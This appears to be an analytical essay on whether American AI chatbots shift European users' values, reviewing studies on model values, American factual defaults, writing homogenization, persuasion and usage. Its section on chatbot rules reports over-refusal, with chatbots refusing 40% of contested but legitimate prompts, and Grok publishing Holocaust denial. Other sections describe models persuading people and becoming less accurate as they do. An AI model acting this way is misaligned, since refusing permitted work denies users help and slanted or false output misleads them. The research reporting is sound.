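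It helps to separate facts about a society from judgments about it. If a Muslim pupil in Lille asks a chatbot whether she should wear her headscarf to school, a useful answer has to tell her that French state schools ban it and that she could face disciplinary proceedings. It should also explain *laïcité* as its supporters understand it, which an answer built around the American First Amendment would not do. The model can do all this without taking the French majority's side on whether the law is fair, and it would be wrong to assume that the pupil agrees with the majority.

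A user who asks how most people in France see an issue has chosen to hear the majority's view and can discount it. If a company silently adds "the user is French" to every conversation, the user hasn't made that choice and can't discount its effect. Wang's results suggest that the model may then answer as if the user were a rather generic French person. The case for adapting to a country's laws, institutions and manners is therefore much stronger than the case for adapting to its opinions, unless the user asks for those opinions.

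## Which values appear in everyday advice, writing and information

Much of what people ask a chatbot barely involves values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. A model classified 56% of them as conversations in which Claude relied mainly on facts. The other 44% called for some judgement, such as requests for career advice or help with a story.

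Models sometimes refuse to answer values surveys, and even the answers they give can be a poor guide to how they respond to everyday requests for advice, writing or information. Someone who asks for a church wedding speech will probably get a religious one, however secular the model's survey answers are, because the response also depends on what the user wants. A factual answer can also be American in a way that no values survey would detect, for instance if it gives a European user the US tax deadline.

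*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, then rewrote each one as a request for advice. For example, a question asking Claude to rate whether homosexuality can be justified became a request from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son had just come out. Claude refused the survey questions 44% of the time when it was not instructed to complete a survey, but it never refused to give advice. It made a clear recommendation in 30% of its advice answers, and in another 61% it presented several views but leaned towards one. Claude was most direct about gender and family, where 80% of its advice answers were clear recommendations, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

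Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with those of Germans (0.86). The United States came 14th of 89 countries (0.77). On 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer was outside the range of national averages. It gave homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Many individual people also fall outside that range, which makes this result less remarkable. Two of Claude's extreme answers are hard to call American. It answered that the death penalty is never justifiable, and it chose 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 means that incomes should be more equal.

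Pourdavood didn't rank countries by how similar their opinions were to Claude's advice, so German opinion may not be the closest. The study tested whether the advice changed when a user began with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from France." Across 12 countries, including the United States, Germany and Sweden, the advice's average position hardly changed. The effect for France was 0.09, less than half the size researchers conventionally call small. French and American users with the same problem would therefore get much the same advice. Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own advice, but a human coder agreed closely with its scores on a sample of 40 answers.

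### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more companies' models with fewer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas in which a person's own wishes conflict with family, custom or authority. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. For each of nine countries, the models received every dilemma in English with the user's country named, and in the local language both with and without the country named. The American version was in English and named no country, which brought the total to 840 answers.

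Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged their scores and subtracted a local-values score based on a related World Values Survey question. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

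The table gives results for five of the ten countries. The audit doesn't state a gap for the United States, but its published scores imply one of about 0.65.

| User's country | Average score of the advice | Gap from local survey score |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | about +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Germany was the only western European country in the audit. The models gave Germans and Americans almost equally individualist advice, and it was about equally far from both countries' survey scores. Japan was the one exception, since the models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than the survey scores would predict. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan.

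But the survey scores are doubtful. Japan scored 5.00, the maximum, for accepting divorce. On the audit's description of its scale, that would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most permissive answer. The audit also seems to have used the wrong questions. It lists question 45 as the divorce question, but in the survey's 2017–2022 questionnaire, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 71, which the audit uses for deference to authority, is about confidence in the government. China's score of 1.00 on it, the most collectivist possible, makes more sense if it reflects the very high confidence in government that Chinese respondents report. If the audit did use these questions, most of its gaps, including the average of 0.76 and the Japanese exception, are differences between the advice and opinions on other subjects.

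The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey, but they have a lesser weakness because the two judging models knew the user's country and agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.58). The scores still suggest that all three models giving advice usually put personal choice first. These models were more cautious about work and tended to advise against openly challenging a manager.

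Naming a country made the advice less individualist in most of the audit, which seems to contradict Pourdavood, but the two studies agree on western Europe. When a user wrote in English and mentioned being from Germany, the advice scored 4.40 for individualism, slightly higher than the 4.23 for the American version.

### What Claude's conversations contain

Dilemmas written by researchers are more dramatic than most of what people bring to a chatbot. To see which values come up in practice, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude label the 308,210 conversations that called for judgement. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide an answer. Claude's most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of these conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). European professionals would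 probably claim all five too, so these results don't help distinguish American values from European ones.

More distinctive values appeared in particular kinds of conversation. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The study did not compare Claude with European advisers, so it cannot establish whether the emphasis on "healthy boundaries" is distinctively American, though the phrase may sound like American self-help.

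Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and tried to redirect them in 6.6%, often when the subject was mental health or relationships. It resisted them in 5.4%, including 3.0% in which it resisted strongly, typically because the user wanted something harmful or unethical. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. A chatbot that mostly adopts its users' aims has fewer chances to promote its own, though it may still influence how people pursue theirs.

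The researchers didn't record where users lived, so they couldn't compare French and American conversations. They also reduced every value to a short English label, even when the conversation was in another language. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but that check can miss values that nobody labelled. Another Claude model identified the values in Claude's conversations, and it may have overlooked any American assumptions built into both models.

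In 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with newer models in *Claude's values across models and languages*, which covers 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages people most often use with Claude. The paper reduces the thousands of values to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigor. After the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Claude leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian, and most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic. It was most candid in Dutch, where it tended to admit its own errors. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore form different opinions of how good it is.

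These differences don't match the divide between America and Europe, and none of the four scales measures views on religion, free speech or the role of the state. The scales also capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The Decoder points out that a Claude model did the labelling again, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language biases in the labels.

### Writing with an American assistant

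People also get help from models with their own writing, sometimes without asking, as when an email program offers to finish a sentence. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how such suggestions affect the writing of 60 Indians and 58 Americans. The participants wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing one key.

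The first suggestions were heavily Western. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. Its first celebrity suggestion was never the one an Indian participant eventually chose. Indians still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did. About 53% of the Indians' final text came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% of the Americans'.

Indian and American texts were more alike when written with suggestions. Their average cosine similarity, calculated from numerical summaries of each text's meaning, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing to see whose writing had changed. Indians' writing became more like Americans' (an effect size of 0.22) to a greater extent than the reverse (0.12), but both effects were small.

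The researchers also trained a simple program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on texts written without suggestions to 83.5% on those written with them. For emails alone it fell from 82.9% to 60%, but there were few emails to test. An email about leave rarely mentions food or festivals, so style must have changed as well as subject matter. The suggestions didn't reduce Indians' grammatical errors any more than Americans', so corrected English is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

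Some changes were easy to see. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used them, also mentioned lamps but wrote more about gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would describe Christmas nearly as well.

The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can change how people write, but it is hard to apply to Europe. No Europeans took part, and French and American customs differ less than Indian and American ones do, so accepting a suggestion such as "Christmas" or "pizza" would hardly Americanize a French person. The participants also wrote in English, whereas most Europeans write to their bosses in their own language, in which a model may suggest different phrases. Some of the effect was homogenization, since Americans who used suggestions also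 wrote more like one another. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Repeating the experiment in France would be fairly easy. Researchers could give some French writers suggestions from an American model and others suggestions from a Mistral model, then see whether either group's letters became more like American ones. The comparison with Mistral would matter most because it could separate the effect of using an American model from the effect of using any model.

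### American facts and American values

For *Of Cats and Cheese* (2022), the French company LightOn gave French prompts to its own French-trained model and, through translation, to an English-trained model. The English model put the motorway speed limit at 65 miles per hour, while the French one gave the correct French figure of 130 kilometres per hour. The English model's estimates of household electricity use were about right for North America and twice as high as the French model's. LightOn found the same problem with questions about the driving age and universal health care.

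These are American facts, and a model can wrongly apply them to France whatever its values are. Telling someone in Lyon that the speed limit is 65 miles per hour misinforms them but doesn't encourage them to value anything differently. Such factual defaults usually disappear once the user names a country, whereas a value can remain even when all the facts are right. For example, a model that assumes a French user needs private health insurance is making a factual mistake. If it describes the French system accurately and then argues that people should be free to go without cover, it is expressing a value.

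Facts and values can overlap. When asked whether a cheese was made from unpasteurized milk, the English model's answer was a warning about bacteria and allergies, while the French model's was praise for carefully selected raw milk from grass-fed cows. The difference is partly about how much risk to accept for good cheese, which is closer to a value than a fact. Facts can also affect what people regard as normal. A new mother in France who hears only about America's 12 weeks of unpaid leave might expect less from her employer than French law gives her.

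LightOn was selling French-trained models and chose its own examples, and both models are now very old. Newer tests show that models still default to American answers. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages, including French, German and Italian, and never named a country. Of the non-English answers, 50% matched or included the American one. If the models had favoured no country, about 26% would have, because some facts are the same in several countries. The excess ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

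The models could usually give the local answer too. In 17.5% of responses, they gave it but added the American one unnecessarily. In 6.5%, they gave only the American answer. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model answered September 17, 1787. In another 8.7%, the question was in a language that several countries share, and the models chose the local answer that matched the American one. When asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answered 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

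Post-training strengthened the American default in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. Post-trained models tend to list more possible answers, and the extra answer is often American. The researchers say they tested facts, not values.

Europeans who write in English probably get American answers more often. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. When told to give only one answer, the models assumed the American system in 74.5% of their English responses. Without that instruction, they more often stayed general or compared several countries. The study tested no European language except English. It also cites a guide from Yerty, which warns that chatbots have brought foreign law into British employment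 disputes and missed tribunal deadlines.

Whether models default to American conventions also depends on the subject. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), models used US dollars for about 80% of financial figures but always used metric units for distances in Germany. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures and asked for a temperature, distance or price. When nothing indicated the user's nationality, the models that guessed a country guessed the United States most often, but they mostly answered in metric units.

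Miao and colleagues also found that the best models could identify a user's country about 80% of the time from a single clue, such as a mention of the French shop Fnac, but often still answered in the wrong unit or currency. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background first, most of these errors disappeared in the larger models. Developers could therefore remove much of the American default without changing a model's values. Some tests already penalize this default. *WildSEEK* (2026), for example, marks an answer down if it treats an American agency such as the FDA as the authority when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer clearly warns the user.

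### Rules about what a chatbot may say

American companies also decide which requests their chatbots refuse, and these refusals might be where conflicts with European norms are clearest. Nudity is a likely example, since many Europeans are more relaxed about it than Americans. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* called ChatGPT "a prude" because OpenAI's rules for developers barred sexually explicit or suggestive content except for science and education. In May 2024 OpenAI was reconsidering these rules. Joanne Jang of OpenAI told NPR, as quoted in Reason (2024), that the company wanted to discuss whether erotic text and nude images should always be banned, and that nudity mattered to some users' creative work. These articles don't show how often Europeans met refusals they found absurd, or whether Americans minded less.

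The companies' rules on hate speech have been stricter than American law. *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024) reports that researchers gave chatbots 140 prompts on contested subjects, none of which asked for hate speech, and that the chatbots refused 40% of them. All refused to write posts opposing the participation of transgender women in women's tournaments, though most would write posts in favour. A version in KnowTechie adds that the researchers found the hate-speech policies of six major chatbots too broad under international human-rights law, which protects speech less than the First Amendment does. This is decent evidence that chatbots were one-sided in early 2024. But the refused posts would generally be legal in both France and the United States, and many Americans would object to the refusals too.

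In the best-documented conflict with European law, xAI's chatbot Grok published a post in French in November 2025 claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but generally legal in the United States. According to JusticeInfo's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, the post had a million views, and Paris prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of Elon Musk's platform X. PBS reports that Grok later acknowledged the post was wrong.

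The post clearly conflicted with French norms, but it is weak evidence that Grok was applying an American value. The claim was false, Grok withdrew it, and nothing suggests that xAI's rules allowed it. The French investigation also covers sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images of real people. DW reported that X restricted Grok's ability to "undress" people in pictures after a backlash. French prosecutors were therefore investigating whether one American company had been far too permissive, while another company's model, ChatGPT, drew complaints of prudishness.

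There appear to be no well-documented cases of an American company's rule stopping a chatbot from giving an answer about religion or race that most Europeans would find acceptable. Such cases may still exist. A chatbot might, for example, refuse to help a French teacher explain a cartoon that mocks a prophet. Researchers could test whether American rules are responsible by giving the same borderline requests to American and European models and asking French and American readers which refusals seem reasonable.

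## Whether users take on the values of the models they use

Europeans use American models enough for some influence to be possible. In 2025, 33% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or other content on request) in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The share was 48% in Denmark and 18% in Romania. The difference by age was larger, with 64% of people aged 16 to 24 having used it and 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports that about 25% of the population used it for personal purposes, 15% for work and 9% for formal education.

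Use has grown quickly since then. A European Central Bank survey covered in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) found that 52% of eurozone workers used AI in 2026, twice the 2024 share. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search features had an average of about 185.6 million monthly recipients in the EU over the six months to September 2026. That would be roughly two-fifths of the EU's population, although OpenAI publishes the number because the law requires it and warns against using it for anything else.

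Most of this use involves American products. The German figures below come from a survey of 579 AI users by the digital industry association Bitkom (2026). The French figures come from *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution*, by the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie.

| Chatbot | Share of German AI users, 2026 | French visitors, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | 21.6 million |
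| Gemini | 50% | 2.8 million |
| Microsoft Copilot | 43% | 1.0 million |
| Meta AI | 35% | not listed |
| Perplexity | 7% | 1.3 million |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 4% | 1.5 million |

Le Chat thus reached about 6% of the 24.5 million French people who used a chatbot that month. Most of its users also use American chatbots. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 37 countries, more than half of them European, because people who use other chatbots almost always use one of those three too.

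How people use the tools matters as much as how many use them. In a French survey from June 2025, 73% of generative AI users looked for information with it, 58% had it write or translate text, and 57% asked it for ideas, according to Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026). Any of these uses could convey values, though some, such as translating an invoice, convey very few.

Educated Europeans use generative AI the most, and their answers are already the closest to the models' own. Eurostat found that 49% of people with a high level of education used generative AI, compared with 22% of those with little or no formal education. A graduate in Copenhagen may therefore absorb few new values from a model. Teenagers may be more open to influence, because many of them are still working out what they think.

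### Values before and after a conversation

The most direct test of whether models change values is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026), an experiment with 200 American adults. Participants received three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. They read one dilemma at a time, wrote the advice they would give, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

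Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), Claude (Sonnet 4.6) and Gemini (3 Flash) to discuss the dilemma for up to ten minutes. They instructed every model to be a "thinking partner" that neither recommended a decision nor promoted any value. The other 50 people read a fixed text, which the same three models had helped to write, setting out the considerations already in the dilemma. The comparison therefore measures the effect of talking with a model relative to reading a text that models helped to write.

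The questionnaire consists of short portraits of people, like the 21 in the European Social Survey, which participants rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). It has 57 portraits, and the researchers split them into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same one twice. They had checked on another 100 people that the three sets gave similar results. They subtracted each participant's average rating from the scores, to adjust for people who rate everything high or low, and then calculated:

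personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Openness to change covers independence, novelty and pleasure; self-enhancement covers achievement and power; conservation covers security, tradition and conformity; and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature. A positive score means a person gives more weight to their own interests than to relations with others, and a negative score means the opposite. All four groups started with negative scores, between −0.29 and −0.47.

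After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than among people who only read the text. The difference was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, which is small to medium and about what psychologists achieve when they deliberately try to change people's values. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants said they identified more with success and status, but didn't report caring much less about others.

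The effect was short-lived. In the third round, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI, and the differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the chatbot users moving back and the rest from the control group moving up. This follow-up came only one task later, in a session that typically took 29 minutes. The researchers didn't contact participants again after a day or a week.

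The experiment is well designed, but it has gaps. Talking to a model took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think might explain part of the shift. The experiment also used dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, and a conversation about religion or taxes might have changed other values or none.

The bigger difficulty in applying the study to Europe is that all its participants were American. Rahman and colleagues connect the shift to earlier findings that models favour the values of rich Western societies, where people give more weight to autonomy and achievement. But the models moved these Americans away from the values they started with. If the models move the French by the same amount in the same direction, both publics will care more about personal success and the gap between them will stay the same. French people might well dislike that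 influence on their values, but it wouldn't make them more like Americans.

### Deliberate persuasion and unintended slant

Experiments on opinions have found larger and longer-lasting effects, mostly when researchers told a model to take a side. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

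Later experiments suggest this kind of influence is hard to guard against. In one that Rahman and colleagues summarize, most participants didn't notice that a biased assistant had influenced them, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce its effect. The assistant's suggestions also changed attitudes more when people wrote with it than when they only read the same suggestions. In another experiment, researchers told a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five-minute chats with it shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

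Some of the largest trials involved Europeans. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 on experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Hause Lin and colleagues ran a similar test before Poland's 2025 presidential election and found that chatbots arguing for a candidate moved opposing voters by about ten percentage points.

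These trials are more relevant to Mensch's later warning about the power of whoever owns the main "information portals" than to his original claim, because such an owner could instruct a model much as these researchers did. The original claim is about the values that models carry when nobody is trying to persuade anyone, so researchers have to leave the model as it is to test it.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell, Keitaro Okura and Thomas Davidson had 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the American population, read about two little-known historical events. These were a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 for better academic representation of ethnic minorities. Some people read the Wikipedia entries. Others read GPT-4o summaries, for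 which the researchers either specified no viewpoint or asked for a liberal or conservative one. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in tone, framing and emphasis.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the ordinary GPT-4o summaries. The liberal summaries influenced readers of every political leaning, while the conservative ones mainly influenced people who were already conservative.

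A difference of 0.10 is tiny, equal to one reader in ten moving by one point. Karell calls the effects modest and was surprised to find any. He thinks the choice of obscure events helped produce them, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nobody's mind. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. Either way, a model that makes people slightly more sympathetic to strikes is hardly spreading the outlook of the average American.

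The experiments suggest that models can change opinions considerably when someone intends them to, and slightly even without that intent. The values in Rahman and colleagues' study changed more than the opinions about history, but a ten-minute conversation is more exposure than a short text, and the researchers asked about values immediately after a task that had brought them to mind.

### When people become more alike

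Homogenization means that people's values become more alike, which can happen with or without a shift in the average. Suppose five people rate the importance of personal success at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, for an average of 5. If using a model raises every rating by one point, the average becomes 6, but the five people disagree as much as before. If it instead moves every rating to 5, the average stays the same and the disagreement disappears.

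Mensch's claim requires the first effect, and requires it to move users towards American values. The second effect could happen without any American influence, and a Mistral model could cause it as easily as ChatGPT. French people who rely on the same chatbot might all drift towards the French average, which would make France less varied without making it more like the United States.

The evidence for homogenization is strongest in writing. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better on average, but these stories were also more alike. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the writing became less varied and closer to American writing.

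Speech may be changing too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin searched a very large collection of transcripts of YouTube talks and podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and found that speakers began using them more often after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers were surely reading from scripts that a model had helped to write, and words also go in and out of fashion on their own. Using these words also doesn't commit speakers to particular values, such as a view on religion. But the finding suggests that habits can pass from models to people without anyone planning it.

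Values appear to be more resistant to homogenization. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved in the same direction, and by the third round, those who had talked to a model differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. But they still disagreed about which values came first. Their written advice didn't become more alike either, even though each person borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

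A review article covered in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a feedback loop. Models learn from text that is mostly Western, people publish what the models help them write, and developers train the next models on it. "Over time, we may all start sounding very alike," says Yalda Daryani, the lead author. The loop is plausible, but the review adds no new experiment. It is also unclear what Europeans would lose first. They have a larger share of the training text than most of the world, but a Breton proverb or a Slovenian way of declining an invitation is rare enough to disappear without many people noticing.

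### How small effects could add up

Influences too small to notice in one conversation might still matter over several years. Whether they do depends mostly on how quickly each one fades. Suppose that a month of using a model moves someone's answer to a survey question by 0.1 points, and that a share *r* of any earlier movement survives to the next month. After many months, the total levels off at:

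total movement = 0.1 / (1 − r)

If none of the effect lasts from one month to the next, the total never exceeds 0.1 points, however long the person uses the model. If 40% lasts, as in the British persuasion trials, the total levels off at about 0.17. If 90% lasts, it levels off at one point, a quarter of the length of a five-point scale. The formula assumes that the fiftieth month has as much effect as the first. This probably makes the totals too high, because people presumably get used to a chatbot's way of talking and, as they come to agree with it, have less room to shift further.

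The shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment faded within minutes, but values can change for longer. The same paper cites a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later. That exercise had people argue themselves into a named value, which an ordinary chatbot conversation seldom does. To have a lasting effect on a French user, a chatbot would also have to push in the same direction from one conversation to the next, and Claude, at least, expresses very different values depending on the task.

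A brief shift in values can have permanent results if it happens while someone is making a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job in another city may accept it during the ten minutes when personal success seems most important. Their values may return to normal by the evening, after they have signed the contract. Over many such decisions, a population could come to live somewhat differently without its answers to values surveys changing.

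People who never open a chatbot could also be affected. GESTE (2026), an association of French online publishers, reports that 23 million people in France, almost 40% of the population, visited at least one of 232 mostly AI-generated news sites in April 2026. Six months earlier, the figure was 15.7 million. A visit may last only a few seconds, and the total doesn't show which models wrote the articles or what slant the articles had. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), on a comparison of models' English and Chinese answers, suggests that slant could also reach people through articles that journalists edit with AI and lessons that teachers plan with it, but the research didn't measure this.

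Schools are probably the most important route, because pupils are young and schoolwork is compulsory. In the French survey, 68% of users aged 12 to 17 and 73% of those aged 18 to 24 used AI for homework. Across the EU, four in ten people aged 16 to 24 used it for formal education in 2025, according to the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). The history experiment is most worrying here, because its effect depended on readers knowing little about the events, and most pupils know little about most topics. However, French pupils follow a French syllabus and are marked by French teachers, so they will lose marks if they explain *laïcité* as if it were the First Amendment.

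### What could cancel them

Many Europeans distrust AI. Arcep found that 52% of French people did in 2025, down five points from a year earlier. In Germany, 44% of people who don't use AI told Bitkom that they lacked trust in it, and 72% of Germans thought the country too dependent on the United States for AI. Distrust keeps some people away from chatbots, but it may do less to stop the values of those who use them from shifting. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, how much people liked and trusted their model didn't predict how far their values moved, though with 150 chatbot users a weak link would have been hard to detect.

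Users can notice when a model gets their culture wrong. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 605 people in the United States and four Latin American countries discuss contested issues with Meta's Llama in their own languages. The Latin Americans were more likely than the Americans to label the chatbot culturally ignorant, even when the researchers had told it to represent views from their country. One Brazilian compared its answer to an essay for the national school exam. Conversations with a more open-minded version of the chatbot made Americans who enjoyed them somewhat more empathetic towards other cultures, but had no such effect on the Latin Americans. The experiment didn't measure changes in values, but it suggests that an obvious mismatch puts people off. That would offer some protection against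 crude Americanization, but not against the subtle kind that Mensch described.

Chatbots also compete with everything else people read and hear. French users of generative AI preferred a search engine for finding information by 59% to 28%, and Médiamétrie (2026) found that search engines reached nearly six times as many people a day as conversational AI. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 10% of people worldwide get news from a chatbot each week, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. But just 4% of those people regularly click through to the sources, so chatbots may face less competition than these figures suggest. Parents, colleagues and friends also have far more time to influence someone than a chatbot does.

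A model that adapts to its user may have little influence of its own. In Anthropic's study of real conversations, Claude supported the user's values much more often than it resisted them. A devout Pole who asks for help with a christening speech gets a devout speech. This would tend to preserve national differences, and perhaps harden them, since people on every side would be told they were right. Adaptation protects people less from the model's influence when they have no settled view, as with the obscure strike in Seattle.

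American films have filled Europe's cinemas for about a century, and American companies run most of its social media. Yet a wide gap between French and American views on the role of the state remained in 2011, and the gap on religion has narrowed mainly because of changes in America. This history is a good reason to doubt that American media inevitably produce American values. It isn't proof, because French attitudes might have been even further from American ones without Hollywood. Films also differ from AI models in that they can't answer people's questions about their own lives, such as their marriages.

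Some of the influence of American AI replaces that of older American products. A teenager in Lille who asks ChatGPT about a breakup, instead of scrolling through advice on Instagram, has replaced one Californian product with another. To find out how much influence AI adds, researchers would have to know what people did less of when they started using it.

### The study that would settle it

None of these experiments measures whether ordinary use of an American model moves Europeans' values towards American ones. The two that did not alter the models' opinions had American participants, and the British and Polish trials tested deliberate persuasion. Answering the question would take a long experiment in Europe, and most of what it would need already exists.

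Researchers could recruit people in France, Poland and Sweden who seldom use AI and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would get a free subscription to an American chatbot, another a free subscription to Le Chat, and the third something unrelated worth the same amount. Everyone would answer questions about their values at the start, after six months, after a year, and some months after the subscriptions ended. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show how using a chatbot affects people's values, and comparing the first two with each other would show whether it matters that the chatbot is American.

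The result would mean something only if the questions were ones on which Americans differ from the local public, such as the role of the state, offensive speech and how far people control their own success. Religion would be a useful check, because if French participants became more secular, they would be moving away from the average American, an influence that Mensch's claim doesn't predict. Some Americans should also take part, in case both publics are moving in the same direction. The researchers should publish their definition of "more American" beforehand and report changes in the variety of answers separately from changes in the average.

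The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. If people's answers at the start and end correlate at 0.7, accounting for each person's earlier answers cuts this to about 800. Three groups in each of three countries would still require more than 7,000 people, before allowing for dropouts. Many in the third group would start using ChatGPT anyway, at work or through family, which would make any effect look smaller than it is. The researchers could partly correct for this by recording how much each person used each chatbot.

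Outside researchers may soon be able to do part of this with OpenAI's own data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, and according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), it must meet the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act by January 2027. Those rules let approved researchers request a service's data to study risks to society. Usage records couldn't show what people value, but with participants' consent, researchers could combine them with repeated surveys of the same people.
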